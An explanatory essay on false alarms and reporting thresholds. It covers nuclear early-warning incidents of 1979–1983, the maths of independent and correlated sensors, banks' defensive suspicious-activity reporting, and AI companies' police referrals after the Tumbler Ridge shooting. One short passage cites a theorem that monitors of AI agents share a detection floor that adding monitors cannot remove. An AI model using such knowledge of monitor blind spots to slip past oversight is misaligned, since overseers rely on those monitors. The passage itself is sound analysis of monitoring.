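The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another report from Brown to Carter, states that SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles six minutes after the first false display. After 12 minutes the Pentagon's screen showed 200, and shortly afterwards 220 land-based missiles that had supposedly already landed. The numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, they differed between command posts, and no sensor data supported them.

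According to Hart and Goldwater, all the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were false. The Pentagon's duty officer called the threat assessment conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But the conference triggered standard precautions, and an airborne command post in the Pacific took off. The conference ended 32 minutes after the first false display, and SAC ended its alert a minute later.

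The same fault had already caused a six-second false alarm on 28 May. It returned on 6 June, while NORAD was running its computers in the same configuration to find the cause. SAC's crews started their engines again, and that alert lasted 17 minutes.

Investigators blamed a 46-cent chip. NORAD constantly sent messages to test its lines to the other command posts, in the same format as a real warning but with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip replaced some of the zeros with twos at random. NORAD's staff could not see this, because they had no display of their outgoing messages. The message format was arguably the more serious fault, since it allowed one broken chip to turn a test message into a false warning of an attack. NORAD changed the format, and began to display outgoing warnings and check that they matched the incoming data. It also got a separate $16 million test site to prevent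 a repeat of the November incident. It had asked for separate test computers before that incident, but there was no money for them.

SAC also raised its threshold. It would no longer ready its bombers until NORAD expressed confidence in a warning or data directly from the sensors supported it (Budura, 1980, *3/6 June False Indications*). The change prevents needless alerts, but waiting for confirmation could delay the bombers in a real attack from submarines. Brown also worried that repeated false alarms would lead people to ignore a real one, and promised Carter that this would not happen. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the officers could have handled a real attack that arrived in the middle of false data.

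### The Soviet satellites of September 1983

On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system wrongly reported that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at a warning centre near Moscow, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. Soviet radars detected nothing, and Petrov later recalled waiting 23 minutes to be sure that no missiles were coming. The usual explanation is that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for rocket motors.

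There is much less evidence about Petrov's case than about the American incidents, and most of it is what he and other former officers said after the Soviet Union collapsed. Petrov gave sensible reasons for doubting the warning. The system was new, the radars did not confirm the warning, and a surprise attack would surely have involved far more than five missiles.

Petrov had no authority to launch anything, and several more people would have had to believe the warning before a nuclear war began, so the popular claim that he alone prevented one goes beyond this evidence. Barrett and colleagues class the incident as roughly equivalent to an American threat assessment conference, one level below the call that includes the president.

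Petrov's superiors, however, might have been easier to convince than American officers, because people who think an attack is likely need less evidence to believe it has begun. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2018) show that from 1981 the KGB's main objective was "not to miss" preparations for a nuclear strike, and that in 1983 senior Soviet officials feared a Western attack.

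### Why a second sensor helps

Suppose each of two sensors has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving a false warning in some period. If their errors are independent, the chance that both do so is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or 1 in 1,000,000. A supervisor who acts only when both agree has one-thousandth as many false alarms as one who relies on a single sensor. But if each sensor detects 90 per cent of real attacks, both will detect only 81 per cent of them, so the rule also raises the share of missed attacks from 10 to 19 per cent.

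Now suppose a tenth of each sensor's false warnings have a cause that affects both. The chance of a shared false warning is 0.1 × 1/1,000, or 1 in 10,000. The chance that both go wrong separately adds less than 1 in a million, so the total is still about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the figure for independent sensors. If the sensors rarely miss an attack, the first warning multiplies the odds of an attack by about 1,000, but the second multiplies them by only about ten. A third warning, from a sensor with the same weakness, would barely raise the odds further.

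Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, have a theorem about this limit for monitors that watch AI agents in finance. They call it a "non-diversifiable detection floor", because adding monitors cannot remove an error that all of them share. A simple case shows why. Let each sensor's error have a shared part with variance s² and a separate part with variance u². The average of n sensors then has an error variance of

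s² + u²/n

More sensors shrink the second term towards zero but leave the first unchanged.

Satellites and radars work well together because they rely on different physics. Sunlit clouds can fool a satellite's infrared sensor but should not affect a radar. A falling rocket can fool a radar, but an infrared sensor should not detect it because the rocket's motor is no longer burning. A second radar can also help. In October 1979, one of three radars on the West Coast reported, with high confidence, a missile that would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. The object was an old rocket falling out of orbit. *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom, 1979) reports that the duty officer considered a more urgent alert but decided against it because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing.

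The errors of November 1979 and June 1980 arose in NORAD's computers, after the sensors had collected their data. Data from many of the radars reached the other command posts only through these computers, so a single fault could display a false attack on several screens at once. The command posts' displays agreed in November, but this did not confirm an attack because they had the same source. The direct lines from the sensors were valuable because they bypassed the faulty computers. Two sources are independent only if their data follow separate paths all the way from the sensor to the person reading the screen.

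### When false alarms overlap

Even independent false alarms will sometimes coincide. Suppose two sensors each have 50 false alarms a year, each lasting 3.5 minutes. Two alarms overlap if one starts within 3.5 minutes before or after the other, a window of seven minutes. A year has 525,600 minutes, so the expected number of overlaps is 50 × 50 × 7/525,600, or about one every 30 years.

The mathematician Linn Sennott studied such overlaps in the 1980s. Wallace, Crissey and Sennott then estimated the probability that a serious false alarm during a crisis would still be unresolved when leaders had to decide whether to launch. They did not estimate the probability of a crisis.

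The result depends heavily on how much time leaders have. Barrett and colleagues use a typical time of 3.5 minutes to resolve an alarm, taken from this earlier work. If US leaders are willing to act on one type of sensor, the central estimates of their decision time are about 20 minutes for land-based missiles and 3.25 minutes for submarine-launched missiles. For Russia facing submarine-launched missiles, the estimate is effectively zero.

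If there are 100 alarms a year, about eight would occur in a 30-day crisis. If the time needed to resolve them follows an exponential distribution, only 0.3 per cent would last longer than the 20 minutes available for land-based missiles, but 40 per cent would last longer than the 3.25 minutes available for submarine missiles. The chance of at least one alarm not being resolved in time during the crisis is then 2.5 per cent if all the alarms point to land-based missiles and 96 per cent if they all point to submarine missiles. These are not probabilities of war, because leaders could still choose to wait.

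The fuller model, in Barrett and colleagues' *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, uses a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of events that would lead to a mistaken launch. False alarms occur at random, at rates based on the US record from 1977 to 1983. For a false alarm to lead to a launch in calm periods, both satellites and radars must give warnings, senior officers must then take the threat seriously enough to involve the leader, and the leader must decide to launch. Barrett and colleagues assume that Russian procedures are broadly similar. They also include nuclear terrorism that either side might mistake for an attack by the other.

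The model requires only one type of sensor in a crisis. This assumption is based on the account of Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, who wrote that NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, and that any two could justify high confidence in a warning. In a crisis, intelligence already points to an attack, so a single faulty sensor could be enough to produce high confidence in a false warning. NORAD might even have treated an unexplained sensor failure as a sign of attack, since saboteurs could have caused it.

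Accepting weaker evidence is reasonable when an attack is more likely, but only up to a point. In the example with independent sensors, dropping the second sensor makes false alarms a thousand times more common. The odds that a warning is real would then stay the same only if the crisis made an attack roughly a thousand times more likely.

The model's least certain input is how leaders would respond to a warning. Barrett and colleagues found one relevant case from a calm period. In January 1995, Russian radars mistook a research rocket launched off Norway for a possible attack. President Boris Yeltsin reported activating the mobile nuclear command system, according to Global Issues' *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019), but he did not launch. Based on this case, the model uses an average probability of one in three that a leader would launch after receiving a warning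 in calm times. It has no cases for crises, so it treats every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which gives an average of one half. Both averages mostly reflect the lack of data. An alternative version, "Safe Calm", assumes that a mistaken launch outside a crisis is essentially impossible.

The model is more useful for comparing remedies than for predicting the date of a war. Moving submarines further from the other country's coast gives leaders more time, and lowering alert levels part of the time makes them less likely to believe a false alarm. According to a summary by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, both measures reduce the estimated risk, but analysts would first need to check how they affect other risks, including deliberate attack.

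### Near misses or working safeguards

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had come nowhere near launching a nuclear war in June 1980, and that "the total system worked properly" because people had recognised the computer's mistake. An opinion writer for Warrior Maven, a defence news site, relies on their report to argue that later claims of a near miss are greatly exaggerated. But GAO auditors told Congress in 1985 that US forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

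A record without a mistaken launch is, by itself, weak evidence that the risk is low. Four threat assessment conferences without a mistaken launch are consistent, at the 95 per cent confidence level, with a launch probability as high as 53 per cent per conference. Eighty such conferences would rule out only probabilities above 3.7 per cent, and at two conferences a year, that probability would mean a mistaken launch about every 14 years.

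The better argument for safety is that many checks remained. In June 1980 no sensor had reported a missile, NORAD disputed the warning from the start, and nobody had asked the president for a decision. This is good evidence that the system could handle a computer fault in peacetime, but much weaker evidence that it could handle a sensor fault during a crisis. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, argues that the outcome might have been worse if the Soviets had been testing missiles at the same time or relations had been more tense. Sagan also thinks that officials who blame a cheap chip or a wrong tape avoid learning about flaws in the system's design.

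In November 1979 Brown told Carter that the way the system had worked was reassuring. But in June 1980 he told Carter that the new incidents "weaken further my confidence in the computer system". Brown still trusted the human safeguards, but expected that some unrelated fault might one day cause another false alarm.

The two countries' reactions to each other could have made a false alarm seem real. If Soviet forces had noticed American bombers starting their engines, they might have raised their own alert, which American intelligence could then have taken as confirmation of the original warning. When journalists asked about this in 1980, a Pentagon official could not rule it out.

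Odom doubted that better computers would be enough. In a memo that June, *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies*, he asked for an outside inquiry and for forces and command posts that could survive a large attack. The president could then respond later, "not in the five or ten minutes provided by NORAD". A missed warning would do less harm, so the threshold for launching could be much higher.

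## Banks' reports of suspicious transactions

Laundering money means moving it so that nobody can tell it came from crime. Governments cannot watch every account, so they make banks watch their own customers and report the suspicious ones. Bank examiners mostly look for risks to the bank itself, and a launderer can be a profitable customer until someone discovers the laundering, so governments fine banks that fail to report it. They do not fine banks for reporting innocent customers, which gives banks a reason to report on weak evidence.

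### From a payment to the police

Bank software first compares customers' payments with fixed rules and raises an alert when it finds a match. *Using Data Analytics to Identify AML Risk*, an article in the compliance trade magazine ACAMS Today, describes "an enormous volume" of false alerts from such systems. A bank investigator looks at each alert and decides whether to tell the authorities. If so, a bank in the United States sends a suspicious activity report to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a part of the Treasury. The bank must not tell the customer about the report. Police forces and other agencies then search the reports in FinCEN's database.

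In guidance issued with four bank regulators, FinCEN (2025) restates the rule that a bank must report activity involving at least $5,000 if it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" certain kinds of wrongdoing. The bank normally has 30 days to report after it first notices the relevant facts. The rule does not specify how probable a crime has to be. It is deliberately vague because launderers could easily avoid a precise rule.

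Banks and other firms filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in the year to September 2025, or about 13,000 a day, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025*. The review does not include the number of alerts that led to these reports or the number of reports that concerned real crimes.

*Attempts to Dodge Drowning in Data* (Unger and van Waarden, 2009) gives Dutch figures for more of the steps from report to conviction. In 2007, firms in the Netherlands reported 214,040 unusual transactions. The national financial intelligence unit, which receives the reports, judged 45,656 of them (21 per cent) suspicious enough to pass on to prosecutors. Money transfer firms filed most of the reports. Banks filed only 5,900, and the unit judged 48 per cent of these suspicious. Dutch courts convicted 427 people of money laundering that year, though not all of those cases will have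 started with a report.

Italy had 591.4 million transactions worth €15,000 or more in 2012 and 2013, according to *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019). Italian banks sent 112,674 suspicious transaction reports in those years, about one for every 5,200 large transactions, although some reports may have concerned smaller sums.

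Nobody knows the base rate. Gara and colleagues cite a United Nations estimate that launderers move 2 to 5 per cent of world GDP a year, but that is a share of value and a poor guide to the share of payments. The detection rate is also unknown, because the authorities can count only the laundering that somebody eventually discovers. The 21 per cent is only a rough guide to precision, since the Dutch unit may have set aside some reports of real crimes and passed on others that involved no crime.

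### How larger fines can make reports less useful

Like the firms that monitor other companies' networks, banks may report defensively to avoid a fine. Előd Takáts, an economist then at Princeton, was the first to analyse this formally for money laundering, in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2006). He modelled a single bank that handles a payment for a customer. The bank can pay to examine the payment, which gives it a noisy signal that is either high or low. It cannot pass on all its evidence and can only report or stay silent. The authorities then decide how hard to investigate. If they find laundering that the bank did not report, they fine the bank.

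A bank that cares only about its own costs reports when the expected fine for silence is larger than the cost of a report. The chance of laundering at which it starts to report is therefore

reporting threshold = cost of a report / (chance of discovery without a report × fine)

A bank deciding whether to report a payment follows the general cost rule, but with its own costs in place of society's. Suppose a report takes $100 of staff time and the authorities discover 1 per cent of unreported laundering. If the fine for failing to report is $1 million, the bank reports any payment with at least a 1 per cent chance of being laundering. If the fine rises to $50 million, the amount AmSouth Bank paid in 2004, the threshold falls to 0.02 per cent.

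The fine also has to be large enough to make the bank examine payments at all. Suppose that 1,000 in a million payments are laundering, that the signal is right 90 per cent of the time for both laundering and legitimate payments, that examining a payment costs 10 cents, and that the other figures are as before. The bank's cheapest policy then depends on the fine.

| Fine for unreported laundering | Cheapest policy for the bank | Reports per million payments | Laundering reported, of 1,000 | Precision |
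|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below about $1.1 million | Examine nothing | 0 | 0 | none |
| $1.1 million to $90 million | Report payments with a high signal | 100,800 | 900 | 1 in 112 |
| Above about $90 million | Report every payment | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

When the bank reports only high signals, a report multiplies the odds of laundering by nine. Reporting everything raises the detection rate to 100 per cent, but the authorities learn nothing from a report because it leaves the odds unchanged. In the model, the authorities investigate harder when laundering is more likely, so they need reports that show which payments are more likely to be laundering. In this example, they would prosecute about eight times as much laundering with selective reports as with no reports or a report on every payment. Takáts calls the rise and fall of prosecutions as fines grow an "information Laffer curve",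 after the curve that shows tax revenue falling once tax rates are too high.

The model also implies that fines should fall when laundering does more harm. More harm justifies more investigation, which makes the authorities more likely to discover what a bank failed to report. If the chance of discovery doubled to 2 per cent, both limits in the table would halve. Takáts therefore thought the United States may have been wrong to raise fines after the attacks of September 2001.

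Takáts's simplest remedy is to lower the fines. Regulators could also offer a "safe harbor", a period in which they would not fine banks with a good record of reporting. His most original proposal is a fee for every report, which would make banks pay for false alarms. In the example, a fee of $900 on top of the $100 in staff time would raise the upper limit for the fine from $90 million to about $900 million, and the lower limit from $1.1 million to $11 million. A government could thus keep very large fines without receiving a report on every payment. It could return the revenue from the fee to the banking industry, because the fee only has to change a bank's decision about whether to file another report.

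The weakest assumption is that a report is just a yes or no. Real reports describe the customer and the transactions, and Italian banks also rate the risk of each report from 1 to 5. An authority that can rank reports well can put the weak ones at the bottom of the list, as a security centre does with its alerts. Over-reporting then wastes effort but does not destroy the information in the better reports.

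### What happened to reports and prosecutions

Takáts's evidence comes from the United States. FinCEN's fines for failing to report rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. The yearly number of bank reports grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000, and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Federal prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined, although estimates of the amount laundered hardly changed. In 2005 FinCEN complained that banks were filing reports "regardless of whether the conduct or transaction identified is suspicious".

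That complaint is good evidence of defensive reporting, but the fall in prosecutions is weak evidence that defensive reporting did harm. The figures cover only eight years, and prosecutions began to fall before the 2001 law raised fines and before FinCEN imposed its first fine, though other kinds of fines had already grown sixfold since 1996. The count also includes only cases in which laundering was the most serious offence, so it leaves out many drug and tax cases that a report may have helped.

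Gara and colleagues, who worked at the Bank of Italy, had better data for testing whether pressure from supervisors produces only poor reports. Of the 736 banks in their sample, 325 had an inspection in 2012 or 2013. They compared each inspected bank's reports, before and after the inspection, with those of similar banks that had none. Inspected banks sent about 18 per cent more reports. The increase was about the same for reports that Italy's financial intelligence unit rated high and those it rated low, at between one and two extra reports of each kind per bank per quarter. It came mainly from banks that supervisors disciplined after the inspection, even if only with a letter of reprimand.

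The share of high-rated reports did not change significantly, and the estimates make a fall of more than about 2 percentage points unlikely. A bank that only lowers its threshold should add reports weaker than its existing ones, so the inspected banks probably also examined payments more carefully. The published version, *Anti-money-laundering oversight and banks' reporting of suspicious transactions* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2024), reaches a similar view and finds that the extra reports included some relevant to investigators.

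After an inspection, the share of reports that banks rated as high-risk rose by about 7 percentage points, but the authority's ratings showed no such change. Gara and colleagues suggest that the banks may have wanted to look more diligent than they were.

The Italian result is consistent with Takáts's model, in which more pressure improves reports until fines pass the upper limit. The result suggests that Italian banks were still below that limit. A comparison between banks can't show whether the authority received more reports in total than it could handle.

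Dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues (2022), in *Are Bankers "Crying Wolf"?*, studied Italy after 2009, when banks had to start using their own judgement instead of fixed criteria to decide what to report. The share of reports left unanalysed by the authority that receives them rose from 8 per cent in 2008 to 37 per cent in 2011. Among the reports it did analyse, the share it dismissed rose from 7.5 to 21 per cent in 2009. By 2012 both figures were back to about their old level or below, which dalla Pellegrina and colleagues attribute to the authority's new computer system.

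The paper concludes that banks lowered their thresholds, raised more false alarms and missed less laundering. The claim about thresholds is close to circular, since the paper's measure of the threshold is essentially the number of reports relative to recorded crime, with the sign reversed. The paper had no data on missed laundering and inferred the decrease from its model. The finding about the backlog is firmer, and it matters because a report that nobody reads for a year may be useless even if it is correct.

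The Netherlands seems to fit Takáts's theory best. The maximum fine for not reporting was €150,000, while several banks in the United States had paid between $24 million and $80 million. Unger and van Waarden found that Dutch reports, leaving out money transfers, halved from 50,631 in 2005 to 25,093 in 2007, while convictions for laundering rose from 113 in 2004 to 427 in 2007. American banks' reports nearly quadrupled between 2000 and 2007, and the conviction rate fell. Unger and van Waarden put the Dutch rate at 15 convictions a year per million people, against about 3 in US federal courts. (Their total of 1,200 convictions over six years works out at nearer 12.)

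Small fines are only one possible explanation. The Dutch rules of 2005 also raised one threshold for automatic reports by banks from €10,000 to €15,000, which would have reduced the number of reports anyway. Money laundering had been a separate crime in the Netherlands only since 2001, so convictions were bound to rise from a low level. The Dutch authority could also check reports against police, tax and social security records, which helped it find the useful ones regardless of what the banks sent.

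Unger and van Waarden stress legal culture. They doubt that the United States could easily copy the low Dutch fines, because American law relies on severe punishment in many other areas too. The Dutch pattern did not last. DNB, the Dutch central bank, later wrote that the number of unusual transactions banks reported had "risen sharply" as banks tried harder to comply with the law.

### Why critics and defenders cite different numbers

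Nicholas Anthony of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the American system does not work. *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations* (Anthony, 2026) compares the number of reports in fiscal 2025 with the number of tax-crime investigations that began with one. Criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax agency, draw the opposite conclusion from the same data. They report that almost 89 per cent of their investigations had a filing on the main suspect (IRS, 2026).

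Anthony's headline compares an estimated 275 IRS investigations that began with a suspicious activity report with 28.7 million filings of all kinds. Both figures are roughly right, but the 275 should be compared only with the 4.8 million filings that were suspicious activity reports. Another 21.5 million were automatic reports of large cash payments, and about 2.4 million were other forms, mostly declarations of foreign accounts. Anthony also gives 11.7 per cent as the share of IRS investigations that began with a suspicious activity report. According to FinCEN, that is the share that began with any filing, and 89.3 per cent of those began with a suspicious activity report, so the correct share is 10.4 per cent. The estimate of 275 nevertheless matches the correct share of an assumed total of 2,631 investigations.

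| Measure for IRS investigations, fiscal 2025 | Result | What it tells us |
|---|---|---|
| Investigations that began with a suspicious activity report | 10.4% | How often these reports lead the IRS to a new case |
| Investigations whose main suspect had such a report | nearly 80% | How often investigators find one after choosing a suspect |
| Suspicious activity reports per investigation begun | about 17,500 | How rarely a report starts a case at this agency |
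| Automatic cash reports per investigation begun | about 760,000 | The same for reports that involve no suspicion |

(FinCEN's wording of the 80 per cent figure is ambiguous and could mean about 71 per cent.)

If a report is meant to raise an alarm about a crime that nobody has noticed, the relevant figure is the number of cases that began with a report. One in 17,500 is not the precision of the whole system, because it covers one agency, while 464 can search FinCEN's database, and because a correct report may lead nowhere if nobody has time to follow it up. The FBI arrested 5,957 people "tied to" reports in the same year, but FinCEN does not say how many of those cases began with a report.

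If reports serve mainly as an archive, how often investigators find something in it matters more. The 80 per cent figure is relevant here, but interpreting it requires knowing what share of similar taxpayers who have done nothing wrong also have a report on file. If 5 per cent do, a report multiplies the odds of guilt by 16, but if 40 per cent do, it only doubles them. The IRS gives a 98 per cent conviction rate for cases that used filings, again without a figure for cases that did not.

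The 80 per cent is a share of the cases the IRS opened. It leaves out launderers whom neither a bank nor the IRS noticed, so it is not a detection rate.

FinCEN also surveyed about 1,400 users of its database, and 86 per cent said that the data had helped to open a new investigation or examination. This is a share of users, while the 11.7 per cent is a share of cases, so both figures can be true, although Anthony sees a conflict between them. An investigator who opened one case from a report and the next nine in some other way could truthfully answer yes.

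Neither side's figures show how many cases would have failed without the reports. Anthony argues that if investigators mostly use reports after they have a suspect, they should have to get a warrant for the bank records. A warrant is harder to use when nobody knows which bank the suspect uses, but the government can already find out by asking banks. In fiscal 2025 it sent them 1,065 requests about 6,883 people or firms it suspected of money laundering or terrorism, and received 64,259 positive replies. Such requests could replace part of the archive, but not the reports that identify previously unknown suspects.

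Anthony cites an industry estimate that compliance costs $59 billion a year, which covers far more than writing reports. IRS cases that used filings led to more than $450 million in forfeitures and nearly $500 million in restitution over three years. To justify the expense, the system would have to prevent a great deal of crime or contribute heavily to other agencies' cases, and there is no good estimate of either.

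### Automatic reports of large cash payments

US banks must file a currency transaction report whenever a customer deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in a day. Banks don't judge whether the transaction is suspicious, so it makes little sense to call the harmless reports false alarms. *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), by the congressional auditors at GAO, found that law enforcement agencies had used FinCEN's portal to access about 5.4 per cent of the reports filed from 2014 to 2023. This figure does not apply to suspicious activity reports, though critics of the whole system sometimes use it.

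The Treasury set the $10,000 limit for cash reports in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation. The equivalent in 2023 was about $72,880, and GAO calculates that a limit at that level would have cut the number of reports by at least 90 per cent in every year since 2014. The IRS objects that nearly half of the investigations it opened in fiscal 2025 had a main suspect with a cash report for under $20,000. A higher limit would remove such reports, but the IRS figure doesn't show how many investigations would have failed without them. GAO recommended studying which reports go unused before changing the limit. FinCEN agreed but had not finished that work when GAO asked in September 2025.

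Launderers also know what amount to avoid when the limit is fixed. Many split a large sum into deposits of just under $10,000, which is itself a crime. Banks look for this pattern, but a shopkeeper who deposits takings of about $9,500 after busy days produces it too.

### Customers who lose their accounts

A false report may do a customer no harm if nobody acts on it. One American bank wrongly reported Bob Dole, a former presidential candidate, but this posed little risk to his career. Closing a customer's account does more serious harm. The customer may be unable to receive wages or pay suppliers, and other banks may be wary of someone whose last bank closed their account.

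Banks have a strong incentive to close accounts. If a bank earns $200 a year from a small customer and fears a $50 million fine, it should close the account once it thinks the chance of such a fine is above 1 in 250,000 a year. This calculation leaves out the customer's loss, and the bank will not be fined for closing the account, as it could be for missing a report. DNB reports that Dutch banks tightened their policies on accepting and dropping customers at the same time as they sent more reports.

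FinCEN's annual review gives no number for closed accounts, so the total harm is hard to estimate. The Dutch figures suggest what share of closures might be mistaken. If Dutch banks had closed the account behind every report they filed in 2007, 52 per cent of the closures would have involved transactions that the authorities did not consider suspicious.

Secrecy makes mistakes hard to correct, because customers who do not know what looked suspicious cannot explain it. In September 2026 US regulators clarified how much a bank may say. According to *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Morrison Foerster, a bank may not reveal that a report exists, but it may discuss the underlying transactions, ask where money came from, and tell a customer that a closure or restriction relates to suspected fraud. The regulators' statement does not require banks to explain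 themselves.

### The American reforms of 2025 and 2026

US regulators have begun to reduce the pressure to report. Announcing their guidance in October 2025, FinCEN (2025) quoted a Treasury official who wanted to "de-prioritize low-value activity". Under the guidance, banks do not have to file a suspicious activity report on cash transactions near $10,000 unless they have reason to suspect that the customer is avoiding the limit. They also do not have to separately review every customer they have reported to see whether the activity has continued. Many banks had treated a suggestion from 2000 about repeat reports every 90 days as a duty, which made reported customers expensive to keep.

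The guidance also confirms that a bank need not document a decision not to report. This could make banks wait for stronger suspicion before reporting. Suppose a report costs $100 and a memo justifying a decision not to report costs $60. Reporting then costs only $40 more than not reporting. With a fine of $10 million and a 1 per cent chance of discovery, the bank reports once the chance of laundering reaches 1 in 2,500. Without the memo, it waits until the chance is 1 in 1,000. Dropping the memo has the same effect on the bank's decision as a $60 reporting fee, without anyone having to pay it.

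It is uncertain whether banks will stop writing the memos. The guidance did not change the law, and FinCEN had never formally required the memos. A compliance officer who expects an examiner to ask about a missed case may well keep writing them.

In April 2026 FinCEN and three bank regulators proposed that banks focus on their riskiest customers and activities, and in July the Federal Reserve made a proposal for the banks it supervises. Supervisors would focus on "significant or systemic" failures instead of "isolated, technical, or immaterial" ones. In Takáts's terms, this would lower the expected fine for a single missed transaction without lowering the maximum. Morrison Foerster still described the rules as proposals on 26 October 2026.

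Large penalties have continued. FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in penalties in fiscal 2025, a year that included a case against TD Bank, and fined UBS Financial Services $125 million in August 2026 for wilful violations. Banks can't know whether an examiner will regard a handful of missed cases as isolated or systemic, so some will probably keep reporting defensively. The 4.8 million reports of fiscal 2025 came before the new guidance, so they don't reflect its effect. Fewer reports in later years would save banks work, but would help investigators only if the reports banks stopped filing were mostly weak ones.

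## When an AI company should tell the police about a user

Banks are legally required to report suspicious customers, but AI companies have mostly made their own rules about reporting users who talk of violence. Plaintiffs in the United States are now asking courts to hold one AI company liable for failing to make a report. The largest companies scan the conversations of hundreds of millions of people, nearly all of whom will never attack anyone. Many harmless users write about violence because they are working on a novel, following the news or angry with someone.

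### The Tumbler Ridge case

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar shot her mother and stepbrother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She then killed an educational assistant and five pupils aged 12 and 13 at her former school before killing herself. These details come from police, as reported by the Guardian and Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026).

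About eight months earlier, OpenAI had banned her from ChatGPT. O’Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, described that decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister. An automated system detected the account in June 2025, and human reviewers then examined it to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer her to the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer it to the police, because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning".

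The disagreement among staff is known only from press reports, and the letter does not mention it. TechCrunch's *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter’s chats* (2026) reports, citing the Wall Street Journal, that employees argued over whether to contact Canadian police about her descriptions of gun violence. British Columbia, which is suing OpenAI, alleges that safety staff recommended calling the police and that the chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders overruled them. The province relies on whistleblowers who spoke to the same newspaper, so its allegation does not independently confirm the newspaper's report.

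After the police released her name, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account, which its system for spotting returning offenders had missed. She opened the account after the ban, according to a court order described in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026).

Others besides OpenAI had some warning. TechCrunch reported that Van Rootselaar had made a game on Roblox that simulated a mass shooting in a mall. Local police had also been to her family's home after she started a fire while on drugs.

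### Flagging, banning and notifying

OpenAI flagged the account for review, banned it and decided not to notify the police. Each decision has its own threshold because the consequences of a mistake differ.

| Decision | What follows | Harm from a false alarm | Harm from a missed threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | A reviewer reads the conversation | Some minutes of work and some loss of privacy | Nobody looks at the account |
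| Ban | The user loses the account and can appeal | A harmless user loses a useful service | A future attacker keeps the chatbot's help |
| Notify | Police may visit, search or arrest the user | Fear, exposure of private conversations, perhaps detention | Police lose a chance to prevent an attack |

A reviewer deciding whether to ban a user needs to know whether the user broke the rules, which is usually clear from the conversation. Deciding whether to notify the police requires predicting what the user will do offline, so a reviewer can be certain that a ban is right and still think an attack very unlikely.

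Bans are also far too common for a company to report every one to the police. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026 for violations of all kinds, including use from unsupported countries. If it had reported every ban, police would have received about 63,000 reports a day. Users filed 398,000 appeals and Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans, but it could not have undone any police visits that those bans had led to.

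Companies make many reports to outsiders when the evidence is nearly conclusive. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child abuse cases in the first half of 2026. At Anthropic, 84 per cent of such reports came from software that matches files against known abuse images. A match is strong evidence that a crime has already happened, and US law requires companies to report it. Violent conversations usually provide only weak evidence that a crime will follow.

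OpenAI has recently added milder responses. According to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026), ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation when a user seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account if this happens repeatedly. Since July, OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts if it deactivates their teenager's account over violence.

### How OpenAI lowered its threshold

Before the attack, OpenAI's standard for calling the police was an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others" (quoted in Geist, 2026, *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*). *Our commitment to community safety*, which OpenAI published in April 2026, still requires an imminent and credible risk, but reviewers now need less evidence to find one. The user no longer has to state the target, means and timing of an attack, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult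 cases. O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June 2025.

O'Leary dated these changes to "the past several months", so OpenAI may have made them before the attack. If so, OpenAI had a rule that would have caught Van Rootselaar but had not applied it to her old account. Rechecking old bans whenever the criteria change would take far less work than monitoring every user and might have found her in time.

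The requirement that a risk be imminent is harder to defend. It spares the police many reports about people who are only venting, but this attack came about eight months after the ban. Even a reviewer who correctly guessed in June that she would kill someone might not have called the danger imminent. But police who received a report that early would have needed a way to monitor her until February.

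OpenAI referred users to law enforcement more than 200 times between July and September 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). That is about two referrals a day, or at most about one user in a million. OpenAI did not disclose how many referrals led to charges or how many it had made in earlier quarters. It has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027.

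A few cases have become public. In March a 25-year-old financial analyst in Florida told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month, and described waiting for her in a car park with a gun. OpenAI told the FBI, and he later pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation (박, 2026, *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*). The police referral worked well, but the case is a poor test of the looser criteria because he had stated a target, a method and a deadline.

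OpenAI cited the case of a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son. He was released on 13 August after 54 days in custody, so the arrest came in June, before the quarter with the 200 referrals. His lawyer denies his guilt and objects that investigators received his messages without ChatGPT's replies.

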